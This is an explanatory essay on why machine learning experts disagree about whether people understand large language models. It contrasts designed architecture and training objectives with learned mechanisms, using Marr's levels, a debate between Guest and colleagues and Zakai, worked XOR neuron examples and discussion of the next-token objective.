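# Why machine learning experts disagree about whether we understand language models

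## How a language model is made, and what "understanding it" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the start of a document or conversation, it computes how likely each possible next word is. It produces answers, essays and program code by adding one likely word after another. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Each model contains an artificial neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers. People write the operations, and an automatic procedure called training sets the numbers.

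Specialists disagree about whether anyone understands the result. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) write in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that computer scientists "have created systems that they do not understand". Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) write in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* that people do know the structure of such systems, "because we designed and built them". Neither side disputes how a model is made. Much of the disagreement is about which part of that process, or which of its results, the word "understand" refers to.

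### From design to assistant

The companies behind many leading models keep private both the training data and the final values of the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, publishes both. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, code and intermediate versions of a family of models, the larger of which has 32 billion parameters. Some commercial models are far bigger, but they go through broadly the same stages.

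People first write the architecture, which fixes what operations the network applies and in what order. Olmo 3, like other modern language models, uses an architecture called the transformer. Before text reaches the network, a separate program cuts it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. For example, one common program splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and turns these into the numbers 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The network replaces each number with a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates the vectors layer after layer. An operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The vector for "bat" might start with traces of both the animal and the sport, and lose those of the animal if "baseball" came earlier in the text. Finally, the network turns the last vector into a probability for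 every token in its vocabulary. The intermediate numbers it computes for a particular text are called activations. Many of them come from neurons, units that each sum their weighted inputs and apply a simple fixed function to the result.

People choose the design down to small details. For instance, in three out of every four layers of Olmo 3, attention reaches back only 4,096 tokens, a limit the team set partly to keep running costs down. But the design doesn't specify that "bat" has to do with baseball. That association depends on the parameters, which are still random at this stage.

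People also choose the text. The main stage of Olmo 3's training used a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic papers, code and other sources. The team settled many questions about the data by training small models and comparing their scores. Choosing sources and filters is different from knowing what the text contains. Someone reading 250 tokens a minute, day and night, would need about 45,000 years to read it all.

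Next comes the training objective, the score that training pushes the parameters to improve. In the first and longest stage it is next-token prediction. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its error at that point is −log *p*. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Over a text of *T* tokens the average error is

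L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p(token *t* | all earlier tokens; θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters together. People wrote this formula, and it fits on one line.

Gradient descent then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each parameter would lower the error, and moves the parameter slightly in that direction. In its simplest form the rule is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the list of parameters, ∇L(θ) is the slope of the error for each one, and η sets the size of the step. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained on batches of about 8 million tokens, so the 5.5 trillion tokens in its main training stage took nearly 700,000 steps. People chose the rule and the step size, and applying the rule repeatedly produced the 32 billion values. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, compares the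 process to growing a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how the plant works.

At this point, the model continues any text the way similar text continues in its training data, so it may follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. For Olmo 3, this involved training on examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then on problems where good results were rewarded, such as correct solutions in mathematics. People picked the examples and defined the rewards, and optimisation again found the parameter changes that raised the score.

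People who build language models make many of their choices by trial, which blurs the line between what they chose and what the training process found. A builder can know exactly which setting went into a model and have no better reason for it than that it scored well. Ettinger and colleagues write that the theory of post-training is "less developed", so they ran each stage several times. For the first stage, they tried four step sizes side by side, each on 256 processors for 36 hours. The larger model ended up with a larger step size than the smaller one, which they call unintuitive.

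In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) draw the same main distinction as most later writers, between the code used to train a network and what the network learns from data. The architecture, objective and learning rule fit into a few pages of code, which people understand and teach to students. Most of the information in a working network comes from the data and ends up spread across the weights. The paper is mainly about networks that recognise images or play the board game Go, but the distinction also applies to language models.

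### Four things a claim can be about

Someone who says that people do, or do not, understand language models may have any of four things in mind.

| What the claim is about | Example question | What an answer looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | What operations does the network apply? | The design, as diagrams, equations or code |
| Training objective | What did people train it to do? | The formula for the score, with the examples and rewards of post-training |
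| Mechanism | How does it add two numbers? | The procedure and internal representations that the trained network uses |
| Prediction | What will it do with an input nobody has tried? | A forecast, made before running the model |

Mechanism needs its own row because a network with the same architecture and objective could get 48 + 27 right by storing the answer, by carrying digits the way children learn to, or by some method that no school teaches. Gyges points out in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that a model cannot store every possible sum, so one that adds reliably must have some way of adding. Reading the training code does not reveal what that method is. Interpretability researchers look for it inside the finished network, and Gyges notes that this is odd because people normally reverse-engineer machines that somebody else built and kept secret.

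The two camps also use the word "mechanism" differently. When Guest and colleagues say that people know the "mechanistic structure" of neural networks, they mean the structure that people designed. When interpretability researchers say the mechanism is unknown, they mean the procedure that training produced. The two claims can therefore both be true. From here on, "mechanism" means the learned procedure.

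Anyone who has a model's parameters can observe what it does with an input by running it. Predicting what it will do means working out the answer beforehand, by a shorter route than the full calculation. Researchers can read every parameter and record every activation, but according to Quanta Magazine, they have little luck using them to tell how the model will respond to a new prompt. The phrase "black box" is therefore slightly misleading for a model with published weights, because researchers can see what is inside but have trouble following it.

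Knowing how a system works can make it possible to predict what it will do. kripken (2026), a blogger with a background in neuroscience and computer science, gives the example of a traditional chess program. An opponent who knows that the program calculates only three moves ahead can set a trap that takes four. But the opponent could also estimate that depth by playing many games, without looking inside the program, so some prediction is possible from behaviour alone. Guest and colleagues argue that experts understand computational systems even though all such systems, "from pendulums to databases", behave in ways people cannot predict. If they are right, a model's surprising behaviour does not by itself show that its makers fail to understand it. Anyone who thinks it does would need to explain what kind of surprise a person who really understood the model would have avoided.

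People often ask why training a network to predict text gives it abilities that nobody explicitly trained it for, such as keeping track of what a character in a story knows. This question does not fit neatly in any row, because an answer would have to connect the objective, the data and the mechanism. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott counts it among the main things people mean when they say that nobody understands these models. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, he imagines a machine of cogs and levers that people train to give off certain patterns of exhaust fumes, and that turns out to have learned to drive. Its makers know the parts and what they rewarded, but they cannot say why it learned to drive or which cogs steer it.

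### Marr's three levels

Cognitive scientists have long sorted questions about understanding a system into three levels, using a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr. He illustrated it with a cash register. The top level, called computational, covers what the machine computes and why. The register adds, and addition is the right operation because shoppers expect the same total whatever order their items are rung up in, and expect to pay nothing overall for an item they buy and return. The middle level, called algorithmic, covers how the machine represents numbers and the steps it uses to combine them. It may use decimal digits and carry from right to left, or it may work in binary. The bottom level, called implementation, covers the physical parts, such as gears or circuits. Each level constrains the others only loosely, so a shopkeeper can be sure that the register adds without knowing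 how it does so.

For a language model, the training objective belongs roughly at the top, the mechanism in the middle and the architecture at the bottom. kripken argues that this arrangement explains the whole dispute, because people know the top and the bottom, and one side thinks that is enough while the other is asking about the middle. This is helpful as a first sketch. Ku and colleagues support part of it. They say that computer scientists do not understand their creations, but also that the training objective is something "we understand well", because humans define it explicitly.

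These levels fit language models only roughly, and the architecture fits worst. kripken puts the network's mathematics at the bottom level. Keller and Eisenmann put the computer chips there and describe the transformer's series of matrix multiplications as the algorithm. That makes the middle level sound well known, although they also say the procedure behind a network's decisions is hard to understand. Ku and colleagues place artificial neurons and the circuits they form at the level of implementation, so what interpretability researchers study is spread over two levels. As a result, people can correctly say that we know a model's algorithm, if they mean the multiplications the software prescribes for any input, and also that we don't, if they mean what a particular trained network accomplishes with them.

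Marr's top level, the problem a system solves, is harder to specify for a language model than for a cash register. Designers build a cash register to add numbers, and it does so. They train a language model to predict likely next tokens, but when a user types in a sum, the problem to solve is addition, which may not appear explicitly in the training objective. So knowing the objective is not enough to know every problem the model has learned to solve. Predicting a model's behaviour is not one of Marr's levels, since a prediction may draw on any of them or only on a record of past behaviour.

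### What explanation requires

Most of this debate concerns what philosophers of science call explanatory understanding, which means understanding why or how something is the case. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, condenses several rival theories of it into a short set of conditions. A person needs an explanation that is free of irrelevant information and correct, at least in its central respects. The person must accept the explanation, with justification, and be able to work with it, for example by inferring what would have happened if the facts had been slightly different. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, similarly holds that a person must grasp a correct explanation, not just possess it.

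By this standard, a complete list of a model's parameters is not yet an understanding of how the model adds numbers. The list is accurate, but most of it is irrelevant to any single sum, and a person cannot draw inferences from it without using a computer to do the calculation.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Henk de Regt argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Lillicrap and Kording write that nobody they know "feels that they grasp" how trained networks process information, which on its own would be weak evidence that nobody understands it. Their stronger evidence is that they could not say how a network distinguishes a cat from a dog, beyond pointing to the weights and the elementary operations.

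Explanatory understanding also comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the occasion. Khalifa, in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, describes a driver who knows little more than that pressing the pedal makes the car go. On the road, that counts as understanding why the car moves, but in a repair shop it doesn't. The same applies to language models. Lillicrap and Kording argue that for someone who wants to build the next model, knowing the architecture, the objective and the learning rule is far more useful than having the finished weights. By that standard, the builders understand a good deal. But the same knowledge may explain almost nothing to someone who wants to know why a model gave a dangerous answer to one patient's question.

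### Whether the models understand

All of this concerns people's understanding of language models. Whether the models themselves understand language is a separate, older argument. Khalifa lists understanding a language, as in "Schatzi understands German", separately from understanding why something happens, and Beisbart likewise sets aside the question of whether networks understand anything. Answering one question doesn't settle the other. An engineer may know every gear in a mechanical calculator and still argue about whether it understands arithmetic. A parent with no theory of how the brain handles grammar has no doubt that a child understands a story.

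Whether people understand language models and whether the models understand anything are easily confused questions. *Understanding Large Language Models*, a chapter by Keller and Eisenmann, covers what people know about the models and ends with a debate about what the models genuinely understand. kripken describes a more consequential confusion, in which people reason that because nobody understands human consciousness or neural networks, the networks may be conscious. This does not follow, since two things can be poorly understood for different reasons. The reverse inference also fails, because a full account of how a model adds would not by itself show that the model understands nothing.

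## Understanding the architecture: does building a model mean knowing how it works?

The architecture is the part of a language model that people know best, because somebody had to write code for each of its operations. Guest and colleagues go further and argue that because people designed and built neural networks, they already know how the networks work. Whether that follows depends on how much of a working model its design determines.

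### What a transformer computes

The calculation starts with a table that has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. When token 66291 comes in, the program copies row 66291, which is a vector of several thousand numbers in a large model. Engineers call this step embedding. They choose the length of the rows, and training sets the numbers in them. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, often several dozen, each with an attention step and a feed-forward step.

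Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, the network multiplies the vector by three tables of weights to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and uses the results to mix their values. In the usual notation,

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, with one row per token, and d is the length of a key. QKᵀ contains a score for each pair of query and key, calculated by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the products. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. Softmax turns each query's scores into shares that add up to 1, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

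Suppose that "bat", in "the baseball bat", scores 0 with "the", 2 with "baseball" and 1 with itself after the division. Raising e to each score gives 1, 7.39 and 2.72, so their shares of the total are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The network mixes the three values in those proportions, so two thirds of the mixture comes from "baseball". A layer runs many such calculations side by side, each with its own tables, and adds their combined result to the vector for "bat". Without position information, the scores would not depend on word order, so many recent models rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position.

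The feed-forward step works on each token separately. Its basic part is the neuron:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Each neuron multiplies each incoming number *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the products, adds a constant *b* called the bias, and applies a fixed function *f* to the total. One common *f* turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With inputs 1 and 3, weights 2 and −1, and a bias of 0.5, the total is 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the output is 0. Thousands of neurons receive the same vector, and another table of weights combines their outputs into a vector of the original length, which the network adds to the token's vector. Many recent models use a slightly more elaborate neuron with the same kind of arithmetic.

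After the last layer, the network multiplies the final vector by one more table to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. A separate rule, usually a weighted random draw, picks the next token. Then the calculation runs again on the longer text. The only other operation is some rescaling that keeps the numbers in a manageable range.

Experts on both sides of the dispute agree on what arithmetic a language model does, and that it can be inspected, altered and repeated. A model with 32 billion parameters does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, or about 64 billion operations. Anyone who has the weights can save any of the intermediate numbers, or change one partway through and let the calculation continue. The same weights, input and random draw give the same text, except that processors sometimes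 add numbers in a different order and round them slightly differently.

### The argument from design

Guest and colleagues, who work at Radboud University in the Netherlands, set out to refute what they call mysterianism about neural networks. In philosophy, mysterianism is the idea that people cannot understand the human mind. The three consider it a mistake to apply that idea to a machine whose workings people engineered. Their argument has five premises:

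1. People know the structure of neural networks, because they designed and built it.
2. People know what the networks are for.
3. People know which mathematical function a network is supposed to approximate, namely one that takes the training inputs to the target outputs.
4. People understand how a single unit works, and that understanding carries over to many units.
5. What people do not understand is the data inside the model, which is a different thing from the model.

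The fourth premise rests on a comparison with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. A hospital might use it to estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack from age and blood pressure. The method multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results, and puts the total *z* through an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which gives an answer between 0 and 1. A neuron with that curve as its *f* does the same calculation. Nobody calls logistic regression a mystery, and if people understand one unit, Guest and colleagues ask, "what is the difference when there are many hundreds or thousands?" They take mechanistic understanding to be exactly this kind of knowledge.

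Guest and colleagues' fifth premise is that what people still fail to understand is "the data compressed or stored, lossily or losslessly, inside the model". They compare networks to databases. A library may keep its documents on paper, or digitise them and let readers search with a query language, but either way a reader who wants to learn something has to study the documents. They see the history of the field similarly. "More data is what changed", they write, from nine thousand data points in 1988 to 14 million images in 2018 and then to nearly everything people have put on the internet.

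The argument's first premise is enough to refute the claims that a language model contains anything beyond arithmetic or has a component its builders never put there. The historical remark is weaker, because the design changed along with the amount of data. The transformer dates from 2017, and builders choose between designs because some make better use of the same data than others.

The third premise is true, but it concerns what a network is *supposed* to approximate. For a language model, the target outputs are the tokens that came next in the training texts, so they specify what the network should do only on those texts. When a user types a sentence that nobody has written before, there is no target output, and what the network does depends on how it happened to generalize from its training.

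### The reply from the middle level

In June 2026, Alon Zakai, a Google software engineer with a doctorate in neural computation who blogs as kripken, answered the preprint. He accepts its first three premises, which cover the top and bottom of Marr's three levels, but objects that they leave out the procedure in the middle.

Zakai explains the gap with a traditional chess engine, a program that people wrote line by line. At the top level, the engine takes a board position and picks a move, with the aim of winning. At the bottom level, it is C++ or other code running on a processor. An opponent could know both of these facts and still not know how the engine chooses its moves. It may use a long list of memorised positions and their outcomes, calculate several moves ahead and score the resulting positions (with three points for a knight and five for a rook), or combine the two.

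An opponent would want to know whether a chess engine relies on memory or calculates its moves. There are too many chess positions to memorise, so an engine that relied on memory alone would blunder once the opponent played something odd enough. An engine that calculates misses threats beyond its search depth. Having the physical machine doesn't reveal these weaknesses. Even an opponent who had the source code would read it to find out things like the search depth, which are facts about the middle level.

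The argument from design works for a traditional chess engine because its programmer wrote the middle level too. A programmer who decided that the engine would search three moves deep knows that it does because they designed it that way. The builder of a chess-playing neural network designs less of the machine and makes no such decision. The builder chooses the layers and supplies the games, and gradient descent finds weights that produce good moves, whether by memory, calculation or some other method.

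Language models raise the same question. Zakai asked Claude to describe a scene in which a soldier shouts at a large man called Crevyzik to run, and it correctly summarized the scene in one sentence. The name presumably appears nowhere in the model's training text. The formula for attention doesn't show whether the network works out which words are names and then treats them as interchangeable, as algebra treats *x* and *y*, or does something cruder that usually gives the same result.

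Kästner and Crook, philosophers at the University of Bayreuth, made a related point in 2024. The functional organisation of a neural network, meaning which parts do which jobs, comes out of machine learning, so researchers have to discover it, much as biologists discover what an organ does. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, a 2026 paper|

 on how much biological detail neuroscientists need, describes the reverse situation. Models of how the brain tracks the direction of the head, for instance, work well although they leave out ion channels, dendrites and most other physical detail. There, researchers have a useful account of the procedure with little of the machinery in it. For language models they have all of the machinery, and often no account of the procedure.

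Zakai answers the fourth premise with an analogy from physics. In one sense, a person who understands a single billiard ball understands any number of them, because each follows the same simple laws. But physicists who knew those laws had to develop statistical mechanics to learn how very large collections of particles behave, and everyone agrees that it added to their understanding. A defender of the preprint could reply that the extra knowledge was only a consequence of the laws. A network small enough to work through by hand gives a more direct test than an analogy.

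### Three neurons

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, with both weights set to 1, and its function *f* gives 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. With a bias of −1.5, the total is above zero only when both inputs are 1, so the neuron computes AND. With a bias of −0.5, a single 1 is enough, so the neuron computes OR.

No choice of weights makes this neuron compute XOR, or "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. XOR would require four things:

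- For inputs 0 and 0, the output must be 0, so b ≤ 0.
- For inputs 1 and 0, the output must be 1, so w₁ + b > 0.
- For inputs 0 and 1, the output must be 1, so w₂ + b > 0.
- For inputs 1 and 1, the output must be 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, which is the same as w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b is zero or negative, −b is at least zero, so w₁ + w₂ + b must be above zero, which contradicts the last condition.

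Three neurons can compute XOR. The first computes OR and the second computes AND on the same two inputs, and the third takes their outputs as its inputs. If the third neuron has a weight of 1 for OR, a weight of −1 for AND and a bias of −0.5, it outputs 1 only when OR is 1 and AND is 0, which is XOR. If only the third neuron's weights are changed, to 0 for OR and 1 for AND, the same three neurons with the same connections compute AND.

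| Inputs | OR neuron | AND neuron | Output with weights 1 and −1 (XOR) | Output with weights 0 and 1 (AND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who has the complete design of this network and understands each neuron perfectly still cannot tell whether it computes XOR or AND, because that depends on the values of its six weights and three biases. The network can also compute XOR when no single neuron of the same kind can, so someone who had studied only single neurons would not have seen XOR at all. As a claim about which function a network computes, the fourth premise is false even for three neurons.

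Knowing which function a network computes doesn't establish how it computes it, either. The same design can compute XOR in another way. One neuron outputs 1 only for the inputs 1 and 0 (weights 1 and −1, bias −0.5), another outputs 1 only for 0 and 1 (weights −1 and 1, bias −0.5), and the third computes OR on their outputs. Both versions give the same answers for all four input pairs, so testing inputs and outputs can't distinguish them. This version detects each acceptable case separately, while the earlier version detects that at least one input is on and then rules out the case where both are.

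A defender of the preprint can correctly point out that anyone with the nine numbers can work all this out in a minute, and that people have the numbers for a language model too, at least when its makers publish them. But while the short description ("OR, but not AND") is easy to find from the numbers for three neurons, people have not found one for 32 billion parameters, and there may not be one.

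Lillicrap and Kording propose a demanding test of whether people have such a description. If there were a good intermediate language for what trained networks do, people could use it to write a powerful network directly, without training. This is easy for XOR, as the weights above show. In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording wrote that nobody could do it for networks that recognise images or play Go. Nobody writes the weights of a large language model by hand today, so companies pay to train these models.

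### What the universality theorems prove

Besides making the comparison with logistic regression, Guest and colleagues call neural networks "turbo-charged statistical models" that can provide only correlations. Zakai objects, citing two families of mathematical results.

The first is universal approximation. Mathematicians have proved that a network with enough neurons in a single layer between input and output can match any continuous function to within any margin of error, however small, across a closed, bounded range of inputs. This requires *f* to be of a suitable kind, which includes the S-shaped curve of logistic regression. A single logistic unit isn't enough, as XOR shows.

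The universal approximation theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them or that a network of practical size will be large enough. It also doesn't describe how the network will behave outside the chosen range, and it reveals little about how the network computes its outputs. A sufficiently large table can also approximate any continuous function on a bounded range, simply by looking up stored values. Universal approximation alone is therefore a weak argument against the view that networks only store data.

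Turing completeness is more relevant, because it concerns procedures. A system is Turing complete if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given unlimited time and memory. A transformer that runs once is not Turing complete, because it stops after a fixed number of layers. But a language model can continue a computation by writing out intermediate results and reading them back in, and computer scientists have proved that transformers used this way are Turing complete if they have unlimited room for the text. In practice, a model can take in only a limited amount of text, just as a laptop has limited memory.

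These proofs, too, concern what a network can do when mathematicians choose suitable weights or a suitable prompt. They do show that a network made of simple neurons can behave in complex ways. Similarly, someone who knows every instruction in Python knows every kind of step a Python program can take, but doesn't yet know what a particular million-line program does.

The universality results don't establish which of the possible algorithms trained models use. Zakai says nobody has shown whether training searches the whole space of algorithms or only a small region of it, and that it remains conceivable that training leads only to statistical shortcuts. The results therefore don't refute the claim that networks provide only correlations, but they do show that the claim needs evidence from inside trained networks, because the design alone can't establish it. Some of that evidence counts against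 the claim, such as the finding that networks trained on chess games represent the board internally.

Gyges instead accepts the claim that a language model is a bundle of statistics about words, but compares it to saying that a river is water. The description is accurate, but someone who has to cross a particular river learns almost nothing from it.

### Is it the data or the algorithm that is unknown?

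Guest and colleagues say that people do not understand the data in the model. Zakai says that people do not understand its algorithms, and that the two statements are equivalent because a network compresses its training data. Both sides agree that it does, and there are many ways to compress anything. The writer Ted Chiang, who called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web in 2023, imagined a file with a million worked examples in arithmetic. The best way to shrink it would probably be to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program. On this view, anyone who does not know how the network compressed the data is missing an algorithm.

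The equivalence holds only if "data" has a very wide meaning. If it means only the training data, a person could know all of it and still not know the procedure the model uses. In the XOR example, everyone knows all four rows of training data, but the rows don't reveal which of the two solutions training would find, and those solutions work differently. The same can happen with a full-scale model. Anyone with enough storage can search Olmo 3's training data for every passage containing 48 + 27, but those passages wouldn't show how the finished model adds.

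Conversely, programmers completely understand the search procedure in an ordinary database, but the owner may have no idea what is in the records. Zakai describes a hybrid of the two cases, a chess database that looks up a position and its outcome. If the position is missing, the database calculates two moves ahead and checks whether all the results are wins for one side. Users see only the answer, so they can't tell how much of it came from stored games and how much from calculation, and looking at the stored games wouldn't help them find out.

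Guest and colleagues could be using "data" to mean everything that training left in the weights, including any method for adding numbers or handling names. If so, they and Zakai are ignorant of the same thing. But then the fifth premise no longer limits that ignorance to something outside the model, because "data" would include the method that produces the answers.

The database comparison still has some merit. As Lillicrap and Kording point out, an adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that a famous song has red ones in it. No principle connects these facts, and people learn them one by one from the world. Much of what a language model has stored must be like this, and for such facts "we don't know what is in the data" fairly describes our ignorance, though it fits arithmetic much less well.

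### How much of this is about the word "mechanism"

The philosopher Hochstein, in *Mechanistic Mayhem*, argues that disputes about mechanistic explanation in the life sciences arise partly because people fail to separate questions about mechanisms, representations of mechanisms, and explanations that use them. Something similar has happened with language models. Guest and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean the designed structure, while interpretability researchers use it to mean the learned procedure. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses "internal mechanisms" for features, circuits and learned algorithms, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use "neural mechanisms" for what a network has learned.

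The two uses do not line up with the two camps. Cybernetic Forests' *The Black Box Myth* is hostile to talk of mysterious machines, much like the Radboud preprint, but it also says "we just don't know what the precise mechanism is". The same writer's companion article, Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth*, says "We know how LLMs work". The writer means that people know the general method, by which models associate words in a vector space, but not how training arrived at particular associations.

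Most of this dispute is verbal, and it goes away if each side replaces the disputed word with "designed operations" or "learned procedure", whichever it means. Both sides accept that people know the operations, the objective and how a single neuron works, and that much of what training put into the weights is unknown.

Someone who understands one unit also understands the operations that many units perform, but not the function the network computes. Experts still disagree about what the weights contain. If networks "exclusively house data", as Guest and colleagues write, then there is no learned procedure worth looking for beyond storage and retrieval. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, assumes nearly the opposite, that trained networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. Defining "mechanism"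 can't settle this disagreement, and neither can the architecture, since a transformer could hold either a lookup table or a method of addition.

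## Understanding the training objective: what "it predicts the next word" explains

People wrote the formula that drives the first stage of a language model's training, so nobody has to discover it. The formula scores how well the model predicts the next word, which explains a good deal of what the finished model does, including some typical mistakes. It doesn't explain everything, because very different procedures can earn the same score, and the companies that make assistants then train them further with other scores.

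### What the score rewards

The score is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Suppose a model has read "She poured the coffee into the" and gives "cup" a probability of 0.25. If the text does continue with "cup", −log *p* for that token is 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the model then gives 0.9 to the full stop that follows, −log *p* for the full stop is only 0.11 nats, and the average over the two tokens is 0.75. A model that always divided its probability equally between two tokens, one of them correct, would score slightly better, at 0.69.

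The loss at each position depends only on the probability the model gave to the true next token. If the model gave "cup" a probability of 0.25 and "cup" came next, the loss is 1.39 nats, whether the remaining 0.75 went to "mug" or to "helicopter". Over billions of texts, though, "mug" is sometimes the next token and "helicopter" almost never is, so a model gets the lowest average loss when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Even that model's loss would be above zero, because the start of a sentence rarely determines how it ends.

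### What the formula explains

The training objective explains fluency almost directly. Ungrammatical continuations are rare in the training text, so a model lowers its loss by giving them little probability. The objective also explains imitation. Gyges points out that if a text contains an argument between Alice and Bob, a good predictor must expect each of them to keep saying the kinds of things they usually say, so it needs some way of keeping track of people's traits. This explains why a model tracks traits, but not how.

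The formula also explains why a model repeats popular errors. Suppose three quarters of the texts that begin a certain sentence about history continue with a false legend, and the rest continue with the correct version. A model that gives the two versions probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 has an average loss of 0.56 nats. A model that gives the correct version a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 3.46 nats. Millière and Buckner (2024) write in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that models trained only in this way have "no intrinsic preference for truthful, useful, or inoffensive language". The surrounding text can help, since the correct version may be more common in an encyclopedia article than in a joke.

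Some failures of planning may have the same origin. During training, the model predicts each token from the true text before it, but in use it has to continue from its own output. In a worked solution to a maze, the next turn is often obvious once the first few are on the page, so a model can easily predict most of the solution without learning how to choose the first turn. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) attributes a failure of planning to this kind of training and not to the transformer architecture, which other critics had blamed. If that's right, fixing the failure requires changing the objective, not just the architecture.

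### What the same score leaves open

An engineer could train the word suggestions on a phone keyboard with the same objective used to train a large language model. A simple version of the keyboard looks only at the last word typed, so it makes the same suggestions after "The capital of Peru is" and "The opposite of hot is". Both systems predict the next word, so that description can't explain why only the language model answers questions.

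The language model predicts the next word far better than the keyboard does, and a good enough score rules out the keyboard's method. But the score doesn't show which of the equally accurate methods the model uses. *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) argues that models with the same error on test data can behave in markedly different ways, for example in how they extend a rule to unfamiliar inputs, how they learn from examples in a prompt, and how well they respond to further training.

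Two models can have the same score on next-word prediction but respond differently to an unfamiliar prompt. Suppose every training and test text consists of some a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "ab" or "aaabbb". These texts obey two rules: the a's come first, and the numbers are equal. Given the prompt "baa", which breaks the first rule, one model might add a "b", which makes the numbers equal, while another might stop. Both can have the same score because none of the training or test texts begins with "b".

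Two models can have nearly the same average loss even if one is much worse at predicting certain rare tokens. Suppose two models differ only on one token in every million, where the second model's loss is 5 nats higher. Their average losses differ by 0.000005 nats. If those rare tokens belong to questions about drug doses, a user may care only about the model's predictions on them.

Skill at predicting the next token is also a poor guide to other abilities. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* cites a 2022 finding that language models predicted the next token of web text better than people did. People who do worse at this task can still plan an essay. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the models may have had more general knowledge to draw on.

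### The re-description fallacy

Critics commonly argue that a language model cannot have some mental capacity because all it does is predict tokens or multiply matrices. Millière and Buckner call this mistake the redescription fallacy. Describing a system in simpler terms doesn't show what it can't do. The critics' reasoning would also imply that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a set of hammers striking strings, and that a brain cannot think because it is a collection of firing neurons.

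Such an argument can still be valid if the critic adds evidence that a system of that kind cannot do the thing in question. For example, "It is only one neuron, so it can't compute XOR" is sound because four inequalities prove that a single neuron of the type described earlier cannot compute XOR. Nobody has a comparable proof that a system trained to predict text cannot plan or reason.

*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. People could call a language model a number cruncher, but they have good reason to prefer "next-token predictor", because the objective explains more about the model than the arithmetic does. Anyone who accepts that reason should also be willing to adopt a description that explains more than "next-token predictor" does.

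The charge of fallacy doesn't apply to every appeal to the training objective. For example, someone can reason that a model trained to predict text should repeat popular errors, and then test whether it does. Exposing the fallacy also doesn't show that a model has any particular capacity. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that converses like an adult by looking up a prepared reply to everything a questioner might say. Millière and Buckner treat the idea that language models are Blockheads as a starting hypothesis for researchers to refute with evidence. They think the evidence already shows that the models do more than look up answers.

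So there is more to explain than the training objective, but those who deny this are right that anyone who says a model does more than retrieve text has to show what else it does. In Part II of "A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models", Millière and Buckner argue that this requires intervening on the model's parts and observing what changes. Inspecting the objective, the architecture or the list of parameters is not enough.

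### From predicting text to earning rewards

"It only predicts the next word" is also an incomplete description of how current models are trained. Olmo 3's training, for instance, used several different scores.

| Stage | What receives a score | What the score depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Each token | The token that came next in an existing text |
| Training on example answers | Each token of the answer | The token that came next in the example |
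| Preference training | A whole response | Which of several responses is better |
| Reinforcement learning on checked answers | A whole response | Whether the result passes a check |

Gyges argues that a chatbot is still autocomplete after post-training, because it now completes text the way a chatbot would. This description fits the training on example answers, which uses the same −log *p* loss on different texts, but it doesn't fit the last two rows.

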